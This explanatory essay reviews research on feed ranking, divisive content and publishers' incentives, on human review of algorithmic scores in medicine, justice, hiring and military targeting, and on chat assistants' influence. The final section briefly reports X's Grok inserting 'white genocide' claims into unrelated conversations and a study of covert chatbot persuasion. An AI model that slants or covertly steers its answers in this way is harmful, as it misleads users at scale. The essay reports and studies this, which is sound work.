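Both re-ranking experiments depended on the researchers' view of what makes a post good or bad for people. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) instead had users judge the posts. In February 2023 they collected, for each of 806 Twitter users, the first ten tweets in the ranked feed and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants read all of these in random order, without being told which feed each came from, and said how each one made them feel and whether they wanted to see more like it.

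Tweets from the ranked feed expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards the political opponents of the reader or the tweet's author, by 0.24. Among political tweets alone, the difference in anger was 0.75. Readers felt worse about their political opponents after the ranked tweets, by 0.17 standard deviations, and slightly better about their own side.

People valued the ranked tweets only slightly more than the chronological ones overall (0.06), and they valued the ranked political tweets less (−0.18). Twitter's own tests had found that ranking made people spend more time on the site. For political tweets, at least, the system was promoting posts that held users' attention but that they said they would rather not see.

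Milli and colleagues then reordered the tweets in each person's feed by what that person said they wanted to see. The new feed was less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the other side. Hostility towards the reader's opponents stayed about the same. Giving people what they ask for could therefore leave them with a feed more dominated by their own side. The researchers avoided most of this problem by breaking ties in favour of less hostile tweets. They had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, whereas a platform could search millions of posts for civil ones from the other side.

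This audit examined what the algorithm selected and did not follow people over time. People can feel worse about the other side after reading a tweet without any lasting change in how they feel. In a study on the same platform later that year, Gauthier and colleagues found no increase in affective polarisation after seven weeks of ranked posts.

### Recommendations on a copy of YouTube

Critics have long suspected that YouTube's recommendations lead viewers towards extreme politics. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 8,883 Americans in four experiments, one about gun control and three about the minimum wage. The researchers built a website that resembled YouTube and used real YouTube videos and recommendations.

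In the first three, participants watched an opening video and then chose what to watch next from four recommendations, up to five videos in total. For half of the participants, two of the four recommendations took the same side as the video they had just watched, and for the other half, three did. Sessions lasted 23 minutes on average.

The slanted recommendations changed what people watched but barely changed their opinions. They lowered the share of liberal videos that conservatives chose by 12 percentage points and raised the share that liberals chose by 6 points. On a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), the only significant effects on opinion were shifts of 0.03 among conservatives and 0.05 among moderates who started with a conservative video, both in the third experiment. The researchers had enough participants to detect effects of about 0.02 to 0.04.

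The fourth experiment tested the "rabbit hole", in which each video is more extreme than the last. Participants watched a fixed sequence of videos that either became more extreme or stayed at the same level, and the increasing extremity had no detectable additional effect on their opinions. The surveys could detect persuasion, since moderates' opinions differed modestly depending on whether they saw liberal or conservative videos.

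These are good reasons to doubt that a single session of biased recommendations radicalises people in large numbers. But the change in viewing was small, since a 12-point difference over four choices per session is about half a video. Unlike YouTube, the site also didn't tailor recommendations to each viewer's history, and participants couldn't subscribe to a channel and keep watching it for months. On X, lasting choices of that kind seem to have been an important part of the effect. Liu and colleagues say they can't rule out effects from long exposure or on a small, susceptible group.

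They also cite an experiment by Haroon and colleagues with more than 2,000 frequent users of the real YouTube. Nudges led people to watch more balanced news but again had no detectable effect on their attitudes.

### The results side by side

The effects in this table are measured in different units, so they can't be ranked by size. "None detected" means the researchers could not distinguish the effect from zero.

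| Experiment | Platform and change | Duration | Outcome | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gauthier and colleagues | X: algorithm on | 7 weeks | Policy and news attitudes | 0.12 standard deviations more conservative |
| Gauthier and colleagues | X: algorithm off | 7 weeks | Policy and news attitudes | None detected |
| Guess and colleagues | Facebook and Instagram: algorithm off | 3 months | Polarisation and political attitudes | None detected |
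| *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* | Facebook: a third fewer posts from like-minded sources | 2020 election period | Eight political attitudes | None detected |
| Piccardi and colleagues | X: fewer hostile posts | 1 week | Warmth towards the other party | 2.11 degrees warmer |
| Piccardi and colleagues | X: more hostile posts | 1 week | Warmth towards the other party | 2.48 degrees colder |
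| Stray and colleagues | Facebook, X and Reddit: five alternative rankings | 6 months | Affective polarisation | 0.027 standard deviations lower |
| Milli and colleagues | Twitter: ranked instead of chronological tweets | One survey of about 20 tweets | Feelings about the other side after each tweet | 0.17 standard deviations worse |
| Liu and colleagues | Copy of YouTube: slanted recommendations | About 23 minutes | Views on gun control and the minimum wage | Mostly none detected; at most 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 |

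## How ranking changes what people publish

These experiments each changed the feeds of a small share of a platform's users, so the people who write posts had little reason to react. They have a much stronger reason when a company changes the ranking for everyone. A newspaper or a campaign team can see which of its posts reached a large audience, and will probably publish more like them. Rivals copy what worked, and some authors whose posts no longer reach anyone stop posting. This changes which posts are available to every reader, including those who use a chronological feed.

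Ranking can change the mix of pages on a platform even if no author starts writing differently. Suppose 20 of a platform's 100 political pages are combative and 80 are calm, and the ranking favours combative posts so strongly that a tenth of the remaining calm pages close each year. After five years, 47 calm pages remain, and the combative share has risen from 20% to 30%.

In *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, Clementson (2026) calls ranking by engagement a "selection environment". In his account, ranking rewards some messages, authors learn what spreads, and the information available to everyone gradually changes. He argues that researchers have concentrated on whether a ranked feed changes the person reading it and have neglected how it changes what people publish.

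### What viewer-level experiments leave out

Suppose 10% of the posts on a platform are hostile, but the ranked feed raises their share to 20% of the posts readers see. Publishers notice that hostile posts do well and write more of them, until 20% of the posts published are hostile.

| | Hostile posts in the chronological feed | Hostile posts in the ranked feed | Difference between the feeds |
|---|---|---|---|
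| Before publishers adapt | 10% | 20% | 10 points |
| After publishers adapt | 20% | 40% | 20 points |

A researcher who randomly assigns people to the two feeds after publishers have adapted will find a 20-point difference in the share of hostile posts they see. But if the platform had never ranked its posts, both groups would have seen 10% hostile posts. Ranking has therefore added 30 points for one group and 10 points for the group that the experiment treats as unexposed. Recruiting more participants would not reveal those 10 points, because both groups see posts from publishers who have already adapted to ranking.

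Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio (2026), in *Ranking for engagement*, raise a similar objection to the null result that Guess and colleagues found on Facebook and Instagram. They argue that an experiment on a small, self-selected fraction of users may miss what happens when a platform changes its algorithm for everyone. Clementson likewise thinks that mixed findings on short-term persuasion do not rule out serious risks to the wider supply of information. His reasoning is sound, but his article is a commentary and does not measure those risks. A null result among viewers could occur whether ranking has a large effect on publishers or none.

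Clementson concludes that his argument points towards better research, audits and platform design. To measure how ranking affects what people publish, researchers would have to change the conditions for publishers. A platform could, for example, show the calmer posts of randomly chosen authors to more people and record what those authors write next. But authors also copy each other, so the control group might change too. A cleaner experiment would move whole countries or language communities to a new ranking at different times. An audit with the same aim would need to sample from everything people post, not just what a feed displays.

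### When producers specialise

Publishers who compete for recommendations could all end up making much the same thing, or each could find a niche. Jagadeesan, Garg and Steinhardt (2022), in *Supply-Side Equilibria in Recommender Systems*, built a mathematical model to find out which happens when. Their model describes each item by a list of numbers, p, such as how funny and how informative a video is, and each user by a list, u, of how much they care about each quality. An item's value to a user is the sum of the products of the matching numbers. The platform shows each user the item with the highest value to them, and each producer makes one item to maximise

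profit = number of users who receive the item − ‖p‖^β

where ‖p‖ is the item's overall quality (the length of the list p as a vector) and β determines how steeply costs rise with quality.

In the simplest case, one user cares only about jokes and the other only about facts. A producer can make one video that is worth 1 to each user, with p = (1, 1) and ‖p‖ = √2. Alternatively, two specialists can each make one video, at a cost of 1 per video.

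| β | Cost of one video for both users | Total cost of two specialised videos |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.41 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 |

The costs are equal at β = 2, which is also the threshold that Jagadeesan and colleagues derive for this case. At or below it, there is an equilibrium in which all producers make the same blend of jokes and facts and differ only in quality. Above it, excelling at everything costs too much, and producers specialise. The threshold depends on users' tastes but not on the number of producers. If all users want the same thing, producers have no reason to specialise.

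In the model, any finite number of producers can specialise in an unlimited range of blends of comedy and reporting. They divide into two distinct genres only in the limit of infinitely many producers. Specialising can also be profitable because each producer faces less competition within a genre, whereas competition reduces profits to zero when everyone makes the same blend.

Personalised ranking can therefore lead to either variety or uniformity, depending on producers' costs and users' tastes. In the model, the platform knows exactly what each user values, which is optimistic. Real platforms instead estimate clicks, comments and shares, so producers compete to provoke those responses, whether or not users value the result.

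### Learning from likes

Most authors learn what works from the likes and shares they receive. Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues tested whether Twitter users express more outrage after others have rewarded them for it (*How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, 2021). They collected 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 users. About half had tweeted about Brett Kavanaugh's confirmation hearings for the US Supreme Court. The others, who were less politically engaged, had tweeted about an airline's forcible removal of a passenger. The researchers trained a classifier on 26,000 tweets to recognise moral outrage, which they defined as anger, disgust or contempt at a perceived wrong, combined with blame or a wish to punish.

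They then compared how much outrage each user expressed in a day with the feedback their outraged tweets had received the day before. They adjusted for each user's number of tweets, number of followers, outrage over the past week and feedback on other tweets. When feedback on outrage doubled, for instance from 5 likes and shares to 10, users expressed 2–3% more outrage on the next day they tweeted. People with a longer history on Twitter responded less, perhaps because they had already learned what their followers liked.

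That is a small effect, and Brady and colleagues acknowledge that these data can't show that the likes caused the outrage. They ran two experiments with 240 people on a simulated Twitter. Participants read 12 tweets from their new network, then chose 30 times between posting an outraged tweet and a neutral one, with an incentive to collect as many likes as possible. In the first experiment, outraged tweets earned more likes on average, and participants chose them increasingly often. In the second, some participants earned more likes for neutral tweets and learned to prefer those. People seem to learn whichever style is rewarded, so a platform that rewarded calm posts might get more of them.

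Participants' choices also depended on what they had read. In the first experiment, those whose feed consisted mostly of outraged tweets were about five times as likely to start with an outraged tweet as with a neutral one. Those who had read only neutral tweets were more likely to start with a neutral one. A feed can therefore influence what people post in two ways, by determining how many people see and can like their posts, and by showing them what others write. The experiments support both effects, but participants were choosing between ready-made tweets to collect likes, which differs from writing under their own names.

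These incentives exist even without ranking. A study covered in PsyPost's *New research uncovers a seemingly universal preference for lower quality news* examined news links on seven platforms in January 2024. On every platform, including those where no algorithm ranked the posts, a user's lower-quality links got more engagement on average than the same user's higher-quality ones. Switching to a chronological feed would leave that incentive in place. Changing the feedback users get may help more. Ceylan and Wood (2026), in *From likes to trusts*, review evidence that likes can make sharing eye-catching but inaccurate posts a habit, and report that trust-based feedback reduced misinformation in their studies without reducing engagement.

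### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018 Facebook changed how it ranked posts for all users, and journalists later obtained internal documents about how publishers reacted. Chief executive Mark Zuckerberg said the aim was to strengthen bonds between users and improve their well-being, because research suggested that passively watching videos and reading news was worse for people than interacting with friends. He expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) describes a second motive that the company publicised less. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and staff feared that users might eventually leave.

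The new measure, "meaningful social interactions", gave 1 point for a like, 5 for an emoji reaction or a reshare without text, and 30 for a substantial comment, message or reshare. Multipliers adjusted the points based on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. To choose these weights, Facebook surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which interactions they found meaningful, according to the broadcaster KEYT.

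Users are not friends with newspapers or political parties on the platform, so these organizations' posts gained mainly from a component called "downstream MSI". It raised a post if the system predicted that people would share it and that others would then comment on it or share it further. This could favor an argument that readers passed on to their friends over an article that they read with interest but did not share.

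The change partly achieved what the company wanted. Tests in August 2018 showed that it had slowed the fall in comments and mostly increased the number of daily users. But in surveys that summer, many users said they felt their feeds had got worse.

### What publishers and parties told Facebook

In autumn 2018 Jonah Peretti, head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that its new ranking favoured divisive material. His example was a BuzzFeed list of things white people are "guilty of saying", which drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people arguing about race. BuzzFeed's posts about animals and self-care did poorly. He wrote that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform".

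Facebook researchers heard similar complaints from political parties in Europe and described them in an internal report in April 2019. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from 50% negative to 80% negative, explicitly because of the new algorithm. Spanish parties told the researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. Some parties said they had changed their policy positions to do better on Facebook.

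These complaints are good evidence that publishers noticed the new incentives, but weaker evidence of how much they changed what they published. BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13% in the first half of 2018, so Peretti had a commercial reason to object. A party that runs a negative campaign may also prefer to blame an algorithm for it.

Dominik Batorski, a founder of the analytics firm Sotrender, compared the Polish complaints with public data for a Washington Post article that Stars and Stripes (2021) republished. After 2018, negative posts were more likely to be widely shared, whereas before then a mix of positive and negative posts had done well. This supports the parties' account of the incentive, but their own posts match that account less well. The opposition party Civic Platform seemed to turn more negative in 2015, when it lost elections, and the governing Law and Justice party became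 more positive on its main page after 2018. Batorski examined only official pages, and much of the parties' online fighting happened elsewhere.

Attacks may also have drawn more engagement long before the change. Kim (2026), in *Negativity vs. Incivility*, studied 1,493 partisan American Facebook pages over 13 years and found that uncivil posts consistently attracted more engagement. Merely negative posts drew angry reactions but fewer likes and shares, and the link between negativity and most kinds of engagement weakened over time. A simple count of negative posts combines insults with gloomy reports, even though users respond to them differently.

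### What researchers measured

Some of the best measurements come from Facebook's repeated changes to the weight of emoji reactions. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) reports that each reaction was worth five likes in 2017 and four in 2018. In 2019 the company's data scientists confirmed that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation or low-quality news. Facebook cut the weight of the angry reaction to zero in September 2020. Its data scientists found that users then saw less misinformation and graphic violence, and were as active as before. These results show that changing a single weight can change what people see, but they don't show whether authors also started to write differently.

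Germano and colleagues estimated the effect of the 2018 change on political attitudes. Using Italian surveys with 26,558 responses, they compared people who used the internet to form political opinions with people who did not, before and after January 2018. The share who placed themselves on the left or right, rather than in or near the centre, rose by 4.6 percentage points more among the internet users; the average across the sample was 36%. The difference became clear only in the third month. Affective polarisation also rose, by about 0.12 standard deviations based on the paper's table (0.067 ÷ 0.57), although the figure in its text is 0.9. In American surveys, the share calling themselves very liberal or very conservative rose by about 7 points more among Facebook users than among users of other social media.

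Facebook changed the ranking for everyone, so these estimates can include the effects of new publishing habits, which the viewer-level experiments miss. They are less reliable than experimental results, because internet users and other Italians may have reacted differently to the general election of March 2018, though the results held when the researchers left out January to March. It is also unclear from the estimates how much of the effect came from publishers. In the researchers' theoretical model, polarisation rises even though the stock of news never changes, because people with extreme views share more, which moves the articles they like up the ranking.

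Facebook's spokesman Andy Stone replied to the 2021 reports by denying that a ranking change was the source of the world's divisions. He pointed out that partisan divisions in America had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. This is a fair answer to anyone who blames Facebook for polarisation as a whole, but Peretti and the Polish parties had made a narrower claim about what the ranking encouraged them to post. Lars Backstrom, a vice-president of engineering, came closer to conceding that claim when he said that people will exploit any optimisation to some extent.

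Facebook had a chance to test the narrower claim. In spring 2020 it reduced the downstream component for posts on civic and health topics, after early tests showed that this limited the spread of false content. Zuckerberg declined to extend the change to other topics if it would reduce engagement. For a time, the same publishers had different incentives when they wrote about politics than when they wrote about sport or celebrities. Facebook could have estimated their response to ranking directly by comparing how their posts on each subject changed, though the pandemic, which began at about the same time, would have complicated the comparison.

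## How scores shape outcomes that a person signs off

Before a doctor, judge or recruiter signs a decision, a score may already have determined which cases they see and which answer takes the least effort. A patient missed by a hospital's risk score usually doesn't know the score exists, so they can't adapt to it the way a publisher can adapt to a new ranking.

### A risk score in American hospitals

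A commercial program that American health systems used in the 2010s shows each stage between a score and an outcome. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined the program's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients of one large academic hospital. Industry estimates at the time suggested that health systems applied such tools to about 200 million Americans a year.

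The software used a patient's insurance claims from one year to predict the patient's costs in the next. Patients above the 97th percentile of predicted cost entered the selection process by default for a care programme that offered extra attention from nurses and more appointments. For patients above the 55th percentile, the hospital sent background information to their own doctor and asked whether they would benefit. Nobody received a prompt about patients below that cut-off. The software only flagged patients, and enrolment depended largely on how doctors responded.

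The hospital wanted to find the patients with the greatest need, and the software used cost as a stand-in. Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, probably because they had poorer access to care and because doctors treated them differently. A Black patient therefore had to be sicker to get the same score. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients had 3.8.

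An ordinary accuracy check would not have revealed this, because Black and White patients with the same score later had about the same medical costs. The cost records, like the crime records in predictive policing, partly reflected what an institution had done.

Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a correction by replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until those at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of patients above the 97th percentile rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. A hospital could not expect that much from retraining its software, because the simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which a model would not have in advance. When the researchers trained new models, changing only the predicted outcome, from cost to chronic conditions, nearly doubled the Black share above the same cut-off, from 14.1% to 26.7%.

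Doctors could correct the score, and the researchers compared the doctors' choices with those made by several simulated rules for filling the same number of places.

| Who gets the places | Black share |
|---|---|
| Patients who actually enrolled | 19.2% |
| Random patients with the same scores | 18.3% |
| Patients with the same scores and the most predicted illnesses | 26.9% |
| Patients with the most predicted illnesses, whatever their score | 29.2% |

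Enrolment after the doctors' review was almost the same as a lottery among patients with the same scores would have produced, and the difference of 0.9 points could easily be due to chance. The third row suggests that the doctors could have corrected most of the bias without changing the software, by choosing sicker patients at each score. However, the simulation ignores practical obstacles to enrolment, and the doctors had the patients' records but not the researchers' predictions of illness.

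### Where the reviewer's discretion shrinks

Spatola (2026) writes in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that keeping a person in the loop is quickly becoming the standard safeguard in American government AI policy, though laws differ in how much human involvement they require.

A reviewer can correct only the cases the software refers. If the hospital's software gives a healthy patient a high score, the doctor can decline to enrol them, but a sick patient who scores below the 55th percentile is never referred. Suppose 10,000 patients are scored and 2% of the 5,500 below the cut-off badly need help. Even a perfect reviewer would miss all 110. Human review is therefore much better at catching false alarms than missed cases, and in hiring or welfare the missed cases may include most of the people with a grievance.

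When a case does arrive, the recommendation is often the default, which the reviewer can accept with a signature but must make an effort to change. Time pressure makes this worse, and Ben Green, who studies algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, says in Hindi's *Green* (2025) that reviewers often have many cases and a tight schedule. If a proper check takes 20 minutes, someone with 60 cases in an eight-hour day can check 24 and must accept the software's output in the other 36 without a proper check, which makes that output the decision.

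Reviewers can also put themselves at risk by disagreeing with a score. A caseworker who follows a wrong score can point to it as the reason for the decision, but one who overrides a score must defend their own judgement. One condition for real oversight in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) is that overriding a score must not harm a reviewer's career where managers measure how many cases staff get through. The paper also recommends training reviewers on cases in which the system is known to be wrong.

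These pressures encourage automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka and colleagues, university students on a simulated flight task followed automated recommendations they would not have made themselves, and checked their other instruments less when they had the automation.

### Whether people correct bad scores

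In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021, revised 2022), Green surveyed 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms. He argues that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect of them, and that the policies therefore lend legitimacy to faulty tools. He cites automation bias, but also argues that people often override algorithms and frequently make the decision worse when they do. He thinks an agency should have to produce evidence that its form of oversight works before it adopts an algorithm.

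Laboratory experiments support both parts. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on judges and risk scores, describes an experiment in which Green and Yiling Chen asked people to predict defendants' behaviour. Those who saw an algorithm's advice predicted better than those who did not, but worse than the algorithm alone. In another experiment, participants changed their predictions after seeing the advice in only 7% of cases. Sele and Chugunova found that human monitors were less likely to intervene when a recommendation was among the least accurate, which is more worrying for anyone who relies on review to catch errors.

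Most participants in such experiments have no professional experience of making the decision and nothing at stake, unlike judges and caseworkers, who often depart from scores.

### Judges and caseworkers

Pretrial risk tools make many errors for a judge to correct. In one systematic review of American tools, the area under the curve (AUC), a standard measure of accuracy, ranged from 0.64 to 0.73. The AUC is the probability that a tool gives a higher score to a randomly chosen defendant who goes on to reoffend or miss court than to one who does not, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. A tool with an AUC of 0.70 ranks about three in ten such pairs in the wrong order.

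The first randomised field trial of such a tool covered 1,891 cases and tested the Public Safety Assessment, which computes a score from nine factors. Judges who saw its recommendation followed it 70% of the time, but they wrongly detained and wrongly released people at rates that did not differ significantly from those in cases where judges did not see it. The 70% figure overstates the tool's influence because it also counts cases where the judge would have made the same decision anyway, such as releasing a first-time shoplifter.

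In Virginia, judges sentencing people for serious crimes responded to risk scores by giving longer sentences to those with higher scores. But they were lenient towards young defendants despite their high scores, and they used the scores less over time. Judges in Kentucky also changed their decisions in response to a risk tool, then gradually returned to their old habits. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions, and that the evidence does not suggest over-reliance.

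It would be risky to extend the evidence about judges to everyone who signs off a score. The good studies cover only a few tools, almost all in the United States. Judges are also senior, independent and used to giving reasons for their decisions, protections that a benefits clerk with a daily quota lacks.

Departing from a score can help or hurt, and *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) summarises examples of each. Call screeners at a child-welfare agency in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of possible neglect or abuse to investigate. By using their own judgement alongside a risk score, they narrowed the gap in investigation rates between Black and White children to 9%, compared with 20% if the agency had followed the algorithm alone. In a related study, child-welfare workers were less likely to follow a score when it misestimated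 the risk, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They did not know the score was wrong, so they must have noticed something else in the case.

A bail reform in Kentucky used risk scores to set a recommended default. Judges overrode that default to impose harsher conditions more often for Black defendants than for comparable White defendants, which increased the racial gap in detention.

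Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025) studied 62 bail judges to find what separates good overrides from bad ones. Some judges outperformed the algorithm. They were less likely to release people accused of violence against an adult or whose cases had aggravating circumstances. Judges who did worse than the algorithm were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which is a weak predictor of whether someone will reoffend or miss court. With so few judges, this is only suggestive, but it fits the child-welfare results. Human review seems to help when the reviewer has relevant information that the model lacks and knows how to use it.

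### Two scores for the same applicant

Many decisions have no correct answer to judge an override against. Lee and colleagues instead asked whether a decision changes when the same person gets a different score. Their experiment used 19,545 applications to a selective American university in the 2022 admissions cycle.

The researchers built two models that were about equally accurate at predicting admission from past decisions, but trained one on a single year of applications and the other on two. The models gave 73% of applicants different scores on a scale from 1 to 10. Admissions officers saw one score, chosen at random, and did not know which model had produced it. This design avoided the ethical problem of deliberately showing officers a bad score.

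Among the 14,305 applicants on whom the models disagreed, showing officers the higher score raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from zero. The effect did not grow consistently with the size of the disagreement. Officers read recommendation letters, which were not given to the models, and the university did not use the scores to admit or reject anyone automatically.

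This is good evidence that an arbitrary difference between two reasonable models need not determine who gets in, but it is less conclusive than it first appears. The standard error implies a 95% range from roughly −0.2 to 1.1 points, and because only about 4% of these applicants got in, an increase of 1.1 points would improve a typical applicant's odds by about a quarter. When the two scores differed, the gap was also only about two steps on average. And because every applicant had a score, the experiment could not detect effects of scoring itself, such as officers reading high-scoring applications earlier in the day.

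An admissions officer who ignores the scores would produce the same null result as one who checks each score carefully. Either officer protects applicants from a bad model, but the one who ignores the scores fails a university that paid for the model to find overlooked talent.

### When many employers share one model

A wrong rejection matters less if the applicant can try elsewhere. But trying elsewhere helps less under algorithmic monoculture, where many decision-makers rely on the same or similar models and so make the same errors.

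Suppose a well-qualified applicant applies to five employers, each of which wrongly rejects such people with probability 0.2. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five reject her is 0.2⁵ = 0.00032. If all five follow the same model, they make the same mistake, and the chance is 0.2. The table also covers a more accurate shared model and a case in which one employer decides independently.

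| Employers | Average number of wrong rejections per applicant | Chance that all five reject | Applicants shut out, per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five independent, error rate 0.2 | 1 | 0.00032 | 32 |
| Five sharing a model, error rate 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 20,000 |
| Five sharing a better model, error rate 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 10,000 |
| Four sharing a model and one independent, error rate 0.2 | 1 | 0.04 | 4,000 |

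An auditor who examined each employer separately would find the same error rate in the first two rows and, like the employers, would call the better model an improvement. Yet that model shuts out over 300 times as many people as five independent employers with twice its error rate. If just one employer decides for itself, exclusion falls by four-fifths.

Monoculture can also hurt the employers. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, modelled firms that each choose between their own ranking of candidates and a common algorithm. They proved that sharing the algorithm can lower the overall quality of hiring, even if it is more accurate than any one firm's own ranking. This can happen in normal conditions, not only after the sudden changes that people usually worry will make a shared algorithm fail everywhere at once. If the algorithm wrongly puts the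 best candidate last, the first firm hires someone else and so does the next, though either might have noticed her if it had ranked the candidates independently.

Different companies' models can fail the same people without being identical. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and Kumar (2022) studied outcome homogenization, the extent to which the same people or groups get bad outcomes from every decision-maker. In tests on standard fairness datasets, sharing training data between models reliably increased it, and the effect was generally larger for individuals than for groups such as races. A check for group discrimination could therefore miss much of the problem. Results were mixed for foundation models, the large general-purpose models that companies adapt to particular tasks, and depended heavily on how a company adapted the model.

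*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) questions whether monoculture raises the risk of systematic exclusion. It also finds that some concerns about people's control over their own prospects favour a single algorithm, while others favour many. The worked example exaggerates the contrast, since real employers were never independent. Recruiters who have never used software may all distrust the same gap in a CV or favour the same universities. The sensible comparison is between the correlation that a shared model creates and the correlation that already existed, which the 0.00032 figure assumes was zero.

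Human review can also lower the chance that all five firms reject a good applicant. If a recruiter at each firm independently overturns half of the shared model's rejections of good applicants, that chance falls from 0.2 to 0.2 × 0.5⁵, or about 0.006. It stays at 0.2 if the software removes those applicants before a recruiter sees them.

### Breast screening in Sweden

A score can reduce human checking and still improve the outcome. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial of breast-cancer screening. Researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to the standard procedure, in which two radiologists read every mammogram.

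In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, an AI gave each mammogram a score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also helped radiologists detect suspicious findings. It could not clear a woman by itself, because a radiologist read every mammogram, but its score determined whether a second radiologist did too.

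The table combines the trial's final results with the detection rates in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper.

| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
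| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. That implies about 1.12 readings per woman instead of 2, so only about one mammogram in eight got a second reading. Across a million women, the difference in detection would mean 1,400 more cancers found at screening, although radiologists did not have to follow any of the recommendations.

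The trial mainly tested whether AI support increased the number of cancers diagnosed between screenings, which are the ones that screening missed. It found no increase. The rate was 12% lower with AI support, but the 95% range runs from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the reduction could be due to chance. The trial does not yet show how many lives the earlier diagnoses save.

This score differs from the American hospital's in three ways. The software looked for cancer, which is what radiologists wanted to find, rather than a stand-in such as cost. Later diagnoses also revealed cases that everyone had missed, whereas the hospital received no such feedback about patients below its cut-off. Finally, the researchers measured how well the software and radiologists performed together, which is what matters to patients, rather than testing the software alone and assuming that people would use it well.

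The result may not hold at other clinics or for later versions of the same software. In a retrospective study of Norwegian mammograms, a newer version of the AI gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, compared with 87.1% for the older one. A software update could therefore change who gets a second reader even if the hospital's written rule stays the same. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when British researchers ran a different system, made by Google, at 12 screening sites, the incoming data differed from the earlier test data and they had to reset the system's threshold.

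### Target recommendations in the Iran war

Militaries also use software that makes recommendations for people to approve. The United States and Israel began a war against Iran on 28 February 2026. In the first 24 hours, their forces struck more than 1,000 targets with the help of the Maven Smart System, an AI-enabled intelligence and command platform that uses Palantir's software. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that one American strike that day hit a girls' school in Minab and killed 156 civilians, including 120 children.

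The Pentagon has not released the findings of its inquiry, and accounts differ on who or what was responsible. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the school as a target. In the same article, the retired general David Petraeus says he believes a human made the final decision. Chennamkulath's *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (2026) traces the error to an intelligence record that nobody had adequately updated after the site changed. Allam's *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (2026) points to policy changes under the Trump administration, which ended a programme for reducing civilian harm in 2025 and lowered the level of authorisation required for lethal force.

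These accounts are compatible. An outdated record could have produced a bad recommendation, which a hurried officer then approved under rules that required less checking than before. If so, Petraeus could be right about the final decision, but that would not settle who was responsible.

Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" window to review each target. The number of strikes isn't enough to confirm this. A thousand strikes in 24 hours would leave 86 seconds per target if one team reviewed every target, but 100 teams working in parallel would have 2.4 hours for each. Planners may also have approved many targets weeks before the war, and an operator may have approved others in seconds. Only records of when reviewers opened and approved each file would show how long each review took.

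## How chat assistants influence users by answering questions

A chat assistant that only answers, advises or helps with writing takes no actions of its own, like a page of search results. Its users have chosen the topic and want an answer, so they may be more willing to believe what they read than people scrolling through a feed. Feeds and search pages also show several items together, while an assistant usually gives a single answer, for which the model has already chosen and weighed the facts. Users have to look elsewhere for anything to compare it with.

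One model can also supply the answers in many products. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) describes a research chatbot called OurAI that ran on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, so a slant in either model would have reached OurAI's users too. The paper also describes how in May 2025 X's chatbot, Grok, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Users noticed that slant because it was so crude. A subtler slant could push everyone who asks about a topic in the same direction, and these effects would add up across a population.

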